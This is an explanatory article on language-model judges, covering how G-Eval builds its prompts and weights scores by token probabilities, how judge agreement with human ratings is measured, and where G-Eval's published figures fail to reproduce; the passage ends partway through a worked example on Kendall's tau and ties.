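# How prompt design and task complexity change the scores of language-model judges, and what G-Eval and calibration do about it

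## What a language-model judge does and how its reliability is measured

A language-model judge is a language model that people use to score, label or compare texts. Most of the texts, such as summaries, chatbot replies and answers to legal or medical questions, come from other language models. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It spread in 2023, once models such as GPT-4 could follow written instructions well enough to use much the same guidelines as human raters. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented commercial deployments since then.

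Before language-model judges, researchers who wanted a quick automatic score mostly counted shared words. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, counts the words and short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. These counts hardly reflect meaning. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, give the example of "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". Adding "not" reverses the sentence's meaning but leaves all its original words in place. Conversation is even harder to score this way, because a remark can have many good replies and the reference is only one of them. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, built a reply from only the ten most common words and punctuation marks in a dialogue dataset. This reply, used every time, scored 3.6 points higher on word overlap than a trained dialogue model.

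On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, three versions of ROUGE had average correlations of only 0.17 to 0.21 with the ratings, according to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the G-Eval method. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Human raters, the alternative, were slow and expensive. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), rating all 1,600 SummEval summaries with ChatGPT cost about $3.20, and human rating was estimated to cost 10 to 20 times as much.

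### The parts of a judging request

*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) divides a judging request into four parts: a description of the task, a definition of the criterion with its rating rules, the text to rate, and a closing line that asks for the rating. The criterion is the quality being rated, such as coherence. The rating rules, or rubric, may be a single sentence or may describe what each score means.

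G-Eval's simple prompt for rating coherence starts with an instruction to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. It then defines coherence as the collective quality of all the sentences and sets a scale from 1 to 5. The rest of the prompt contains evaluation steps that a model wrote beforehand, followed by the article, the summary and a short form with a blank for the score.

Newer requests can be much longer. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked language-model judges to grade analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their request contains the facts of the case, the Court's reasoning as a reference, a four-step legal test, two analyses to grade, three criteria and a template for the answer. It also presents the analyses as the work of law students, though GPT-5.4 wrote them.

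In pointwise judging, the judge sees one text and returns a score or a label for it. In pairwise judging, it sees two texts and returns the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Raina and colleagues combined the two by showing the judge two analyses side by side but asking for separate scores. A well-known weakness of pairwise judging is that the verdict may depend on which text comes first. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the answers in a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. The usual precaution is to run each comparison twice, once in each order.

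The judge returns text, so a program has to extract the score, and this step can also introduce errors. In an experiment where two judges debated their verdicts, Yang and colleagues' program counted any first-round reply it could not read as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened. They concluded that they could not attribute the large changes in verdict to the debate. They advise treating the whole setup as a measuring instrument whose reading depends on the model, the wording of the request, the way the model picks its words and the program that reads them.

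### Token probabilities and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single digit. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. For example, a judge about to write its score might assign probability 0.5 to "3", 0.4 to "4" and 0.1 to "2". These probabilities are its score distribution. A setting called temperature affects which token is then chosen.

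At temperature 0 the judge always picks the most probable token, so here it answers 3. At temperature 1 it draws a score at random with the stated probabilities, so ten runs would give roughly five 3s, four 4s and one 2. A temperature T between 0 and 1 raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5, for example, changes the probabilities above to about 0.60 for a 3, 0.38 for a 4 and 0.02 for a 2.

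Temperature noticeably affects how consistent a judge is. Norman and colleagues, summarising earlier repeat tests, report that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Researchers choose the temperature to suit their purpose. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 for single verdicts, to keep random noise low, and 0.7 when they wanted several votes from one judge.

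Researchers can also read the probabilities of the possible scores directly instead of sampling one score. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had the judge write nothing and took the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5 at the point where its answer would begin. Those five tokens always held at least 0.9997 of the total probability, so ignoring the others lost almost nothing. Some commercial models do not provide these probabilities. Liu and colleagues could not get them from GPT-4, so they estimated them by asking for each score 20 times at temperature 1.

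### Measures of agreement with human ratings

Three correlation coefficients appear throughout the research on judges, all running from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation applied to ranks instead of scores, so only the order of the texts matters. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of texts that the judge and the humans put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

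Other measures compare the scores themselves. Exact match is the share of texts that get the same score from both sides. Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck, since two raters who both give mostly 4s will often coincide:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For kappa, chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each score. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and can treat a one-point difference as less serious than a three-point difference.

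A small invented example shows how far apart these measures can be. A judge scores four summaries, each exactly one point too high.

| Summary | Human rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |

The order is the same in both columns and the points lie on a straight line, so Spearman, Kendall and Pearson all equal 1. Exact match is 0. Chance agreement is 3/16, or about 0.19, so kappa is −0.23. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.71 if it accounts for the size of the differences. The judge picks the same best summary as the human raters, but if every summary with a score of 4 or more is published, it passes two summaries where they would pass one.

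The problem also occurs in real evaluations. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on grading answers against a known correct answer. Thirty-six reached a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, as measured by kappa. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, adds a separate kappa for pass/fail decisions, because a judge's scores can track the grades closely and still put some answers on the wrong side of the pass mark.

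Raw agreement percentages also need careful interpretation. According to Norman and colleagues, a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can hardly explain all of it, because 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70 if two verdicts were used equally often. Their 85% excludes pairs the human experts called ties, but their kappa apparently includes them.

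A correlation also depends on how the scores are grouped. Chiang and Lee distinguish a single correlation over all the texts in a dataset from an average of separate correlations, one for each source document. The average shows whether a judge can tell apart several summaries of the same article. At system level, researchers average the scores of each summarising program and then correlate the averages. ROUGE's correlations are much higher at this level. For factual consistency on SummEval, the Kendall correlation of its single-word version is 0.13 in Liu and colleagues' summary-level results but 0.53 at system level in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Fabbri and colleagues compared each summary with eleven references, which may account for some of the difference. Averaging over a hundred articles also removes a lot of noise.

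### Consistency is not agreement with humans

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when a question is repeated or reworded. Consistency is easy to test because it requires no human ratings, but it is easily mistaken for accuracy. A judge that always preferred the first of two answers would give the same verdict every time it saw them in that order. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this bias in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models agreed almost completely with themselves across repeat runs, yet markedly favoured answers in one position.

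Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured both the consistency of judges and their agreement with people. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the Pearson correlation with the average of nine human raters was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. Disagreement among the raters cannot explain these low correlations, because their ratings correlated with one another at 0.967. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Both models are weak judges by current standards, so the gap between consistency and agreement with people may be a different size for better ones.

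Rerunning a consistent judge does not improve its accuracy much, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five runs of Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Different judges can also make the same mistakes. In the human-rights study, Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict how the Court would rule in recent freedom-of-expression cases and give its reasons. Three senior law students and three language-model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then graded the reasoning in 22 cases. One criterion was how comprehensively the analysis carried out each step of the legal test, compared with the Court's own reasoning. On this criterion, the judges agreed with one another far more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09, but the Spearman correlation between each judge and the students' average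 was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern common to the models rather than the human view of quality.

The students were less divided than their alpha of 0.09 suggests. Their scores fell within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all of them were 4s and 5s. When scores cluster like that, high agreement is expected by chance, so alpha can be low even if raters mostly agree. The students' average scores are also noisy, which limits how closely any judge's scores could correlate with them. On a different criterion, conciseness, the judges agreed with each other slightly less than the students did, at 0.08 against 0.11. Both groups also ranked the three prompts Raina and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4 in the same order. The study is therefore poor evidence that these judges are useless for legal work, but much better evidence that agreement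 among three judges can't replace a comparison with people.

### SummEval, Topical-Chat and QAGS

Most of the early evidence on judges, including G-Eval's, comes from three sets of human ratings that are older than the judges themselves.

SummEval contains 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each summarized by 16 different programs. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowdworkers and three experts rate every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (factual agreement with the article), fluency, and relevance (the choice of important content). The experts' alpha was only 0.41 at first. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they revisited their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores, so the final ratings are not fully independent.

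The correlation between the two groups' ratings is close to zero across the dataset. For example, one summary contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera" but gets its facts right. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for factual consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Fabbri and colleagues used the expert ratings for their own tests of automatic measures. Narayanan shows that the scores of one model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlate at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's scores correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowd ratings are not random. But they hardly vary with which program wrote the summary, so they are little use for comparing programs. To interpret a SummEval correlation, readers therefore need to know which group of raters it refers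 to.

Topical-Chat is a large collection of conversations between people about set topics. The ratings come from Mehri and Eskenazi, who gathered six possible next replies for each of 60 conversations, 360 in all. One dialogue model produced four of the six with different settings, and people wrote the other two. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply on six qualities, using scales that ranged from 0–1 to 1–5. Later work on judges mostly uses four of these qualities, under the names naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses the fact supplied with the conversation). The human replies averaged above 4.2 out of 5 for overall quality and the model's replies below 2.8, so a judge that could only tell human replies from those of this one weak model would already correlate fairly well with the ratings.

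QAGS is the name of an automatic measure that Wang and colleagues proposed, and also of the ratings they collected to test it. Both cover only factual consistency. Three crowdworkers read each of 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 summaries from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, and marked each sentence as consistent with the article or not. The majority decided each sentence, and a summary's score is the share of its sentences judged consistent, so a one-sentence XSum summary can only score 0 or 1. XSum summaries also rephrase their articles much more freely, and people found them harder to check. Alpha was 0.51 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 for XSum.

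## How G-Eval produces a score

G-Eval scores one text at a time on one criterion. The user describes the task and the criterion, a language model writes a short list of evaluation steps, and the judge uses the description and the steps to score each text. G-Eval then averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it, instead of taking the most likely score. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft applied the method to summaries and dialogue. Their prompt for scoring the coherence of news summaries illustrates each stage.

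### The criterion and the generated steps

The user writes the first two parts of the prompt, the task introduction and the criterion with its scale. The introduction includes the instruction to "keep this document open while reviewing", which makes sense only for a human rater. Under the coherence criterion, a summary should be well organised and build from sentence to sentence, not be "a heap of related information". This wording comes from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation evaluations in the 2000s.

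The user then adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and has a model continue from there. At this point the model has the task introduction and the criterion, but no article and no summary. For coherence it wrote three steps, which in shortened form are:

1. Read the article and find its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check that it covers those points and presents them clearly and in a logical order.
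3. Give a coherence score from 1 to 5, using the criterion.

Liu and colleagues included this stage because they considered a short definition inadequate for some criteria, and because writing detailed instructions by hand for every task takes time. In this case the model added little. Steps 1 and 3 would apply to almost any rating of a summary. Step 2 is more specific, but half of it concerns whether the summary covers the key points, which is a separate quality that SummEval calls relevance. A well-organised summary that omits the main point could therefore lose marks for coherence. Chiang and Lee observe that generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion and the instructions.

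The steps are worth reading before they are used. In the diagram in Liu and colleagues' preprint of May 2023, step 3 gives a scale of 1 to 10 but says that 5 is the highest score. The final version gives a scale of 1 to 5. The error may be a misprint or the model's mistake, but a judge given the faulty step would have had two conflicting scales.

The user generates the steps once for each criterion and reuses them for every text. SummEval has 1,600 summaries and four criteria, so it needs only four sets of steps. Differences between summaries' scores on the same criterion therefore cannot come from differences in the steps.

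Liu and colleagues call the steps "auto chain-of-thought", which is confusing because the term usually refers to a model working through a particular problem in writing before it answers. A judge reasoning this way might note that the second sentence of a summary contradicts the first, and then give the summary a 2. The model writes G-Eval's steps before it sees any summary, so they are closer to the instructions a researcher gives human raters. The steps are the same for a summary that scores 2.85 and one that scores 3.40, so they don't explain individual results, although Liu and colleagues suggest that they can.

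In the prompt for rating the engagingness of dialogue replies, the third generated step is to explain the rating briefly, with reference to the reply and the conversation. But the prompt ends with a form that allows only a score, so a judge that follows the form never writes the explanation.

### The form

A program joins these parts to the article and the summary, then ends the prompt with the heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and the label "Coherence:". The judge continues the text, most likely with a digit.

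The form keeps the judge's answer short and should make the score the first token it writes. G-Eval can then calculate the final score using only the probabilities of the possible scores at that position.

Each criterion has its own prompt, so a full evaluation of one SummEval summary takes four requests. The scoring scale depends on the criterion. The engagingness prompt has a scale of 1 to 3 and describes each score, from "dull" to "interesting". Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, a guide to using G-Eval, also gives a scale of 1 to 3 for fluency, but 1 to 5 for the other three summary criteria.

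The prompt for factual consistency on QAGS differs most from the pattern. It has no generated steps or numerical scale, only a yes-or-no question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they turned the answers into scores. The natural way would be to count "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0, which would make the weighted average the probability of "no".

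### Dominant digits and ties

Liu and colleagues found two problems with simply using the digit the judge writes as the final score. On some tasks the judge mostly gives one digit, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the scores hardly vary and correlate poorly with human ratings. The judge also tends to give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties.

Some ties are unavoidable with five possible scores. The 16 SummEval summaries of one article make 120 pairs. Even if the judge spread its scores as evenly as possible, 18 of those pairs would be tied. If it gave ten of the summaries a 3, those ten would produce 45 tied pairs. Each human rating is the average of three experts' whole-number scores, so it can take 13 different values between 1 and 5. A judge limited to five values cannot reproduce all the distinctions in the human ratings.

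Ties remain common with much newer judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines how well judges' scores identify the best of several answers. On a sample of 500 prompts, it reports tie rates of 24.8% for GPT-5.2 and 59.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Rescaling the scores afterwards can't break these ties, because any rule that uses only the score must treat two texts with the same score alike. Separating them requires more information.

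### The probability-weighted score

G-Eval takes that information from the judge's own probabilities. If the possible scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p(sᵢ) is the probability the judge gives to score sᵢ, the final score is:

score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

The G-Eval score is the mean of the score distribution. The formula assumes that the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1. If some of the probability goes to other tokens, the user should first divide each allowed score's probability by the sum of those probabilities. Otherwise, if 10% of the probability goes to other tokens, the final score will be 10% too low.

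Suppose a judge has these probabilities for the coherence of two summaries:

| Score | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Most likely score | 3 | 3 |
| Probability-weighted score | 3.40 | 2.85 |

The weighted score for summary A is 0.05 × 2 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.40. For summary B it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.85. Both summaries would get a 3 if the judge gave only its most likely score. The weighted score ranks A above B because it also reflects the second most likely score, which is 4 for A and 2 for B.

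Weighting addresses both faults by separating summaries that would otherwise tie, including the large group that would all get the dominant digit. It does not necessarily spread the scores widely. If the judge gives 3 a probability of 0.98 for nearly every summary, the weighted scores will all lie very close to 3. This need not harm a correlation, which depends on the scores' relative positions, not on how widely they are spread. But the useful information is then in the second decimal place, where small errors matter.

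The extra detail is useful only if the probabilities the judge assigns to its less likely scores reflect the quality of the text, which the formula doesn't guarantee. For example, if a judge assigns more probability to a 4 because a summary is long, the decimal scores will reward length just as the whole-number scores did.

*TrustJudge* (2025) favors the weighted score because it preserves more information about the judge's probability distribution than the most likely score does. Distributions with the same most likely score often have different means. The paper identifies the information lost by taking the most likely score as a main reason why a judge's separate scores for two answers can conflict with its verdict when it compares them directly. The mean also loses information. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both produce a score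 of 3.00, although the second result deserves much less trust.

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still uses G-Eval's weighted sum as the judge's score, but also compares the judge's full probability distribution over scores with a target built from the human rating. For a human average of 3.7, the target puts probability 0.3 on a 3 and 0.7 on a 4. A judge could reach 3.7 with a quite different distribution, and the difference would count as an error in this second comparison.

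### Twenty answers in place of the probabilities

With GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues could read the probabilities and apply the formula directly. GPT-4 did not provide them, so they sampled 20 answers for each summary and criterion and used the share of answers with each score as that score's probability. If eleven answers are 3, seven are 4, one is 2 and one is 5, the estimated probabilities are 0.55, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05. The weighted score is then the average of the 20 answers. Scoring all of SummEval this way requires 128,000 sampled answers.

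The average of 20 whole-number scores from 1 to 5 is always a multiple of 0.05, so it can take 81 values instead of five. Liu and colleagues give the example of a summary that scores 2.59 for coherence. That is not a multiple of 0.05, so the score probably comes from GPT-3.5's probabilities or is only illustrative.

The larger problem is random error. For summary A in the table, the variance of a single answer is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean:

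(0.05 × 4 + 0.55 × 9 + 0.35 × 16 + 0.05 × 25) − 3.40² = 12.00 − 11.56 = 0.44

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.66. Dividing it by the square root of 20 gives the standard error of the average, about 0.15. If the judge scored summary A in many batches of 20, about two-thirds of the averages would fall between 3.25 and 3.55, and about 95% between 3.1 and 3.7. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so reducing it to 0.05 would take 176 answers.

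An error of this size matters more when the summaries' true scores are close. Summary B's score has a standard error of 0.16, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.22. The true difference is 0.55, so sampling would produce a tie or the wrong order less than 1% of the time. If two summaries with the same spread of answers as A differed by only 0.10, sampling would do so more than a third of the time.

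Sampling also brings back some of the ties that weighting was meant to remove, most often when one digit dominates. For example, two summaries might each have a 0.98 probability of a 3, with the remaining 0.02 on a 4 for the first and on a 2 for the second. Their exact scores are 3.02 and 2.98. With 20 samples, however, each summary has about a 67% chance of receiving only 3s, so the two will tie at exactly 3.00 about 45% of the time.

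In practice, far fewer than 20 answers may be enough to measure a judge's overall agreement with people. Chiang and Lee found that the correlations they got with ChatGPT changed little with the number of answers once they had at least five. With five answers, the standard error for summary A would still be about 0.30. Random errors in individual scores partly cancel out in a correlation over hundreds of texts, but not in a comparison of two particular summaries. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* deals with that kind of comparison.

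 In this 2026 paper, the judge scores each of four competing answers eight times, and the answer with the highest average wins.

The estimate is valid only at temperature 1. At temperature 0, all 20 answers for both summaries in the table would be 3, so the summaries would tie again. At 0.3, the averages would tend towards 3.18 for A and 2.98 for B. The gap would shrink from 0.55 to 0.20, while the average of 20 answers would still change in steps of 0.05.

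Chiang and Lee's results fit this explanation. With generated steps and a score-only form, ChatGPT's Pearson correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.450 at temperature 1, 0.394 at 0.7 and 0.356 at 0.3. For relevance it fell from 0.403 at temperature 1 to 0.263 at 0.3. They used 20 answers at temperature 1 but only five at the lower settings, so the smaller samples may account for part of the drop.

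According to Microsoft's guide, G-Eval uses a temperature of 2, but the paper uses 1. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution, which would move the two example scores to about 3.46 and 2.72. Their order stays the same here, but they no longer estimate the weighted score in the formula. The higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more common, including some that aren't scores.

### How GPTScore differs

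*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) used a language model's probabilities for evaluation before G-Eval did. It measured the probability a model assigns to the text itself, on the assumption that a model instructed to write a good summary will assign a higher probability to a good summary than to a bad one.

For coherence, the prompt is an instruction to generate a coherent summary, followed by the article and "Tl;dr", the internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary. The program then appends the summary under evaluation and reads the probability of each of its tokens, given everything before it. The score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

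GPTScore = w₁ log p(h₁) + w₂ log p(h₂) + … + wₘ log p(hₘ)

Here h₁ to hₘ are the tokens of the summary, and each token's probability is conditional on the prompt and all earlier tokens. Fu and colleagues give all tokens equal weight. For example, a text with three tokens of probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.60, using natural logarithms and weights of 1. With these weights, longer texts tend to score lower because they have more tokens. Weights of 1/m avoid this by averaging the log probabilities.

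GPTScore has no rating scale, so no single digit can dominate its scores, and two different texts will rarely tie. It also works with models too small to follow a detailed rubric. Fu and colleagues tested models ranging from 80 million to 175 billion parameters. But because GPTScore rates a text by its probability, an unusual name or an original phrase can lower the score of an accurate, well-written summary, while a bland sentence may score well.

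Naming the criterion also has only a modest effect. Across the models Fu and colleagues tested on SummEval, adding the instruction raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.380 to 0.402 for coherence and from 0.313 to 0.322 for relevance. Most of the agreement was therefore present without any mention of the criterion in the prompt. In G-Eval, by contrast, the judge receives a definition of the criterion and answers a direct question about it.

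The two methods also need different access to the model. G-Eval needs the probabilities of a few possible answers, which repeated sampling can estimate. GPTScore needs the probability of every token in the text being scored. Sampling whole summaries can't practically provide these probabilities, because the model would almost never reproduce that text. Even if each token had a probability of 0.5, the model would produce a given 60-token summary less than once in a billion billion attempts.

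For dialogue, Fu and colleagues came closer to G-Eval's approach. Their prompt contains a question, such as whether the AI's responses in a conversation are interesting, then the options yes and no, and ends with the answer "Yes". The score then reflects the probability the model assigns to a favourable verdict on the conversation, rather than to the conversation's own words.

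## What G-Eval's experiments showed and what could be reproduced

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on SummEval, Topical-Chat and QAGS, using GPT-4 and an older GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, as judges. The strongest competitor on SummEval was UniEval, a medium-sized model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality. Liu and colleagues reported an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4 and 0.474 for UniEval. The figures for the separate criteria give a different average, so the table below shows both averages.

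| Spearman's ρ on SummEval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Printed average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4 without weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
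| GPT-4 without generated steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4, bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

G-Eval's advantage over UniEval was largest for relevance, at 0.121, and almost nothing for coherence, at 0.007. The advantage depended on GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval did worse than UniEval on every criterion, and its average was slightly below that of GPTScore (0.417), which used the same model.

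On Topical-Chat, G-Eval's average Spearman correlation was almost the same with GPT-4 (0.588) as with GPT-3.5 (0.585), and GPT-3.5 was ahead on engagingness (0.691 against 0.631) and groundedness (0.567 against 0.551). Liu and colleagues conclude that this dataset is relatively easy, which fits the wide gap in quality between its human and model-written replies. UniEval was far behind on Spearman, at 0.417, but close on Pearson, at 0.552 against 0.575 for G-Eval with GPT-4, so the size of G-Eval's lead depends heavily on the measure.

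GPT-3.5 matched QAGS's ratings of factual consistency much less closely than GPT-4 did, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.461 compared with 0.611. UniEval reached 0.575. On the harder XSum summaries, GPT-4 reached 0.537 and GPT-3.5 only 0.406. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that checking facts requires a more capable judge. The QAGS prompt has no generated steps, so these results provide little evidence about that part of the method.

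### The averages in the SummEval table

The four figures for the full method with GPT-4 average 0.536, not the reported 0.514. Part of the difference arises because the fluency correlations changed between versions of the paper while the reported averages stayed the same. In Liu and colleagues' preprint of May 2023, the fluency correlation is 0.455 for the full method, 0.438 without weighting and 0.403 without generated steps. In the version published that December, they are 0.506, 0.505 and 0.483. The figures for the other criteria are the same in both versions.

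The printed averages for the two reduced versions of the method, 0.502 and 0.500, match the preprint's figures, so Liu and colleagues evidently changed the fluency results and kept the old averages. But the full method's printed average of 0.514 fits neither version of the paper, since the preprint's figures average 0.523. If the other three criteria are correct, an average of 0.514 would need a fluency correlation of about 0.42. The 0.514 may be left over from a draft earlier than the preprint, though nothing in either version confirms this. The bare request appears only in the published version, and its printed average of 0.479 is identical to its relevance figure, so the average could be a copying mistake.

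None of this changes the ranking. G-Eval with GPT-4 beats UniEval by 0.040 on the printed average, 0.049 on the preprint's figures and 0.062 on the published ones. The two papers don't show why the fluency results changed or which of them are right.

### Chiang and Lee's attempt to reproduce the figures

Chiang and Lee tried to recover the results without running any model. They took the GPT-4 answers that Liu and colleagues had released, calculated the correlations with the official code, and got numbers "quite different" from the paper's. Their Kendall correlations can be set beside those in the two versions of the paper:

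| Kendall's τ, G-Eval with GPT-4 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, May 2023 | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.433 |
| Recalculated from the released answers | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.409 |
| Published paper, December 2023 | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.433 |

The largest difference from the preprint is in fluency, where the recalculated figure almost equals the one published later. The differences in the other columns are small, but the same answers and code should give identical figures, so either the released files or the calculation must differ from what Liu and colleagues used for the paper.

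Chiang and Lee also found that the released fluency answers came from a prompt without generated steps, while the answers for the other three criteria came from prompts with them. The close match suggests, but does not prove, that the published fluency figure is based on those answers. If so, the fluency result reported for the full method was produced without the generated steps, and the comparison with and without steps is meaningless for fluency.

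The released fluency prompt also does not match the instructions SummEval's human raters had. It asks for a score from 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5, and it describes fluency quite differently. The change of scale does not by itself prevent a high rank correlation, but because the descriptions differ, the judge and the raters are partly scoring different things. When Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT analyse each summary before scoring it, using this prompt significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings. They suggest that having to analyse the text makes a judge follow the written criteria more closely, which moves its scores further from those of raters who had other instructions.

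Chiang and Lee had to write most of the Topical-Chat prompts themselves because the official release covers only SummEval. They also noticed that the caption of the Topical-Chat table names Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, while the column headings use the symbols for Pearson's and Spearman's. The paper's text agrees with the headings.

### How much each part of the method contributed

The last three rows of the SummEval table roughly show how much each part of G-Eval contributes, subject to those doubts about fluency. Removing the generated steps lowered the recalculated average by 0.016, with losses of 0.018 for coherence, 0.014 for consistency, 0.023 for fluency and 0.009 for relevance. Liu and colleagues write that the steps are more useful for consistency and fluency, but coherence lost more than consistency did. The loss for fluency was 0.052 in the preprint, which is probably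 why they single out fluency.

Removing the probability weighting also lowered the average by 0.016. The largest drops were in relevance (0.036) and coherence (0.022), while fluency fell by only 0.001. Weighting helped much more with GPT-3.5, raising the average from 0.346 to 0.409. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4's probabilities were estimated from sampled answers.

The average fell most, by 0.071, when the prompt only asked GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion and left out the detailed task introduction, the definition and the generated steps. Among the criteria, consistency fell the most, by 0.086. The steps alone account for 0.016, so most of the loss probably comes from leaving out the text that people wrote, especially the definition of the criterion.

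Even so, GPT-4 with the bare request averaged 0.465, close to UniEval and well above the full method with GPT-3.5. The choice of judge therefore mattered more than anything G-Eval added to the prompt. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and Chiang and Lee questioned whether differences as small as those the generated steps made are statistically significant.

### Why weighting raised one correlation and lowered another

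The weighted scores had higher Spearman correlations than the unweighted ones on every criterion, but lower Kendall correlations. For coherence, weighting raised Spearman's ρ from 0.560 to 0.582 and lowered Kendall's τ from 0.472 to 0.457. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher unweighted Kendall correlations to ties, which Kendall's measure counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. This explanation is incomplete, because ties normally pull τ towards zero if the divisor is the total number of pairs. Ties can raise τ only if the formula also reduces the divisor when there are ties, as the common version called τ-b does.

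An invented example with six summaries reproduces the pattern.

| Summary | Human rank (6 is best) | Whole-number score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2.9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3.6 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 3.1 |

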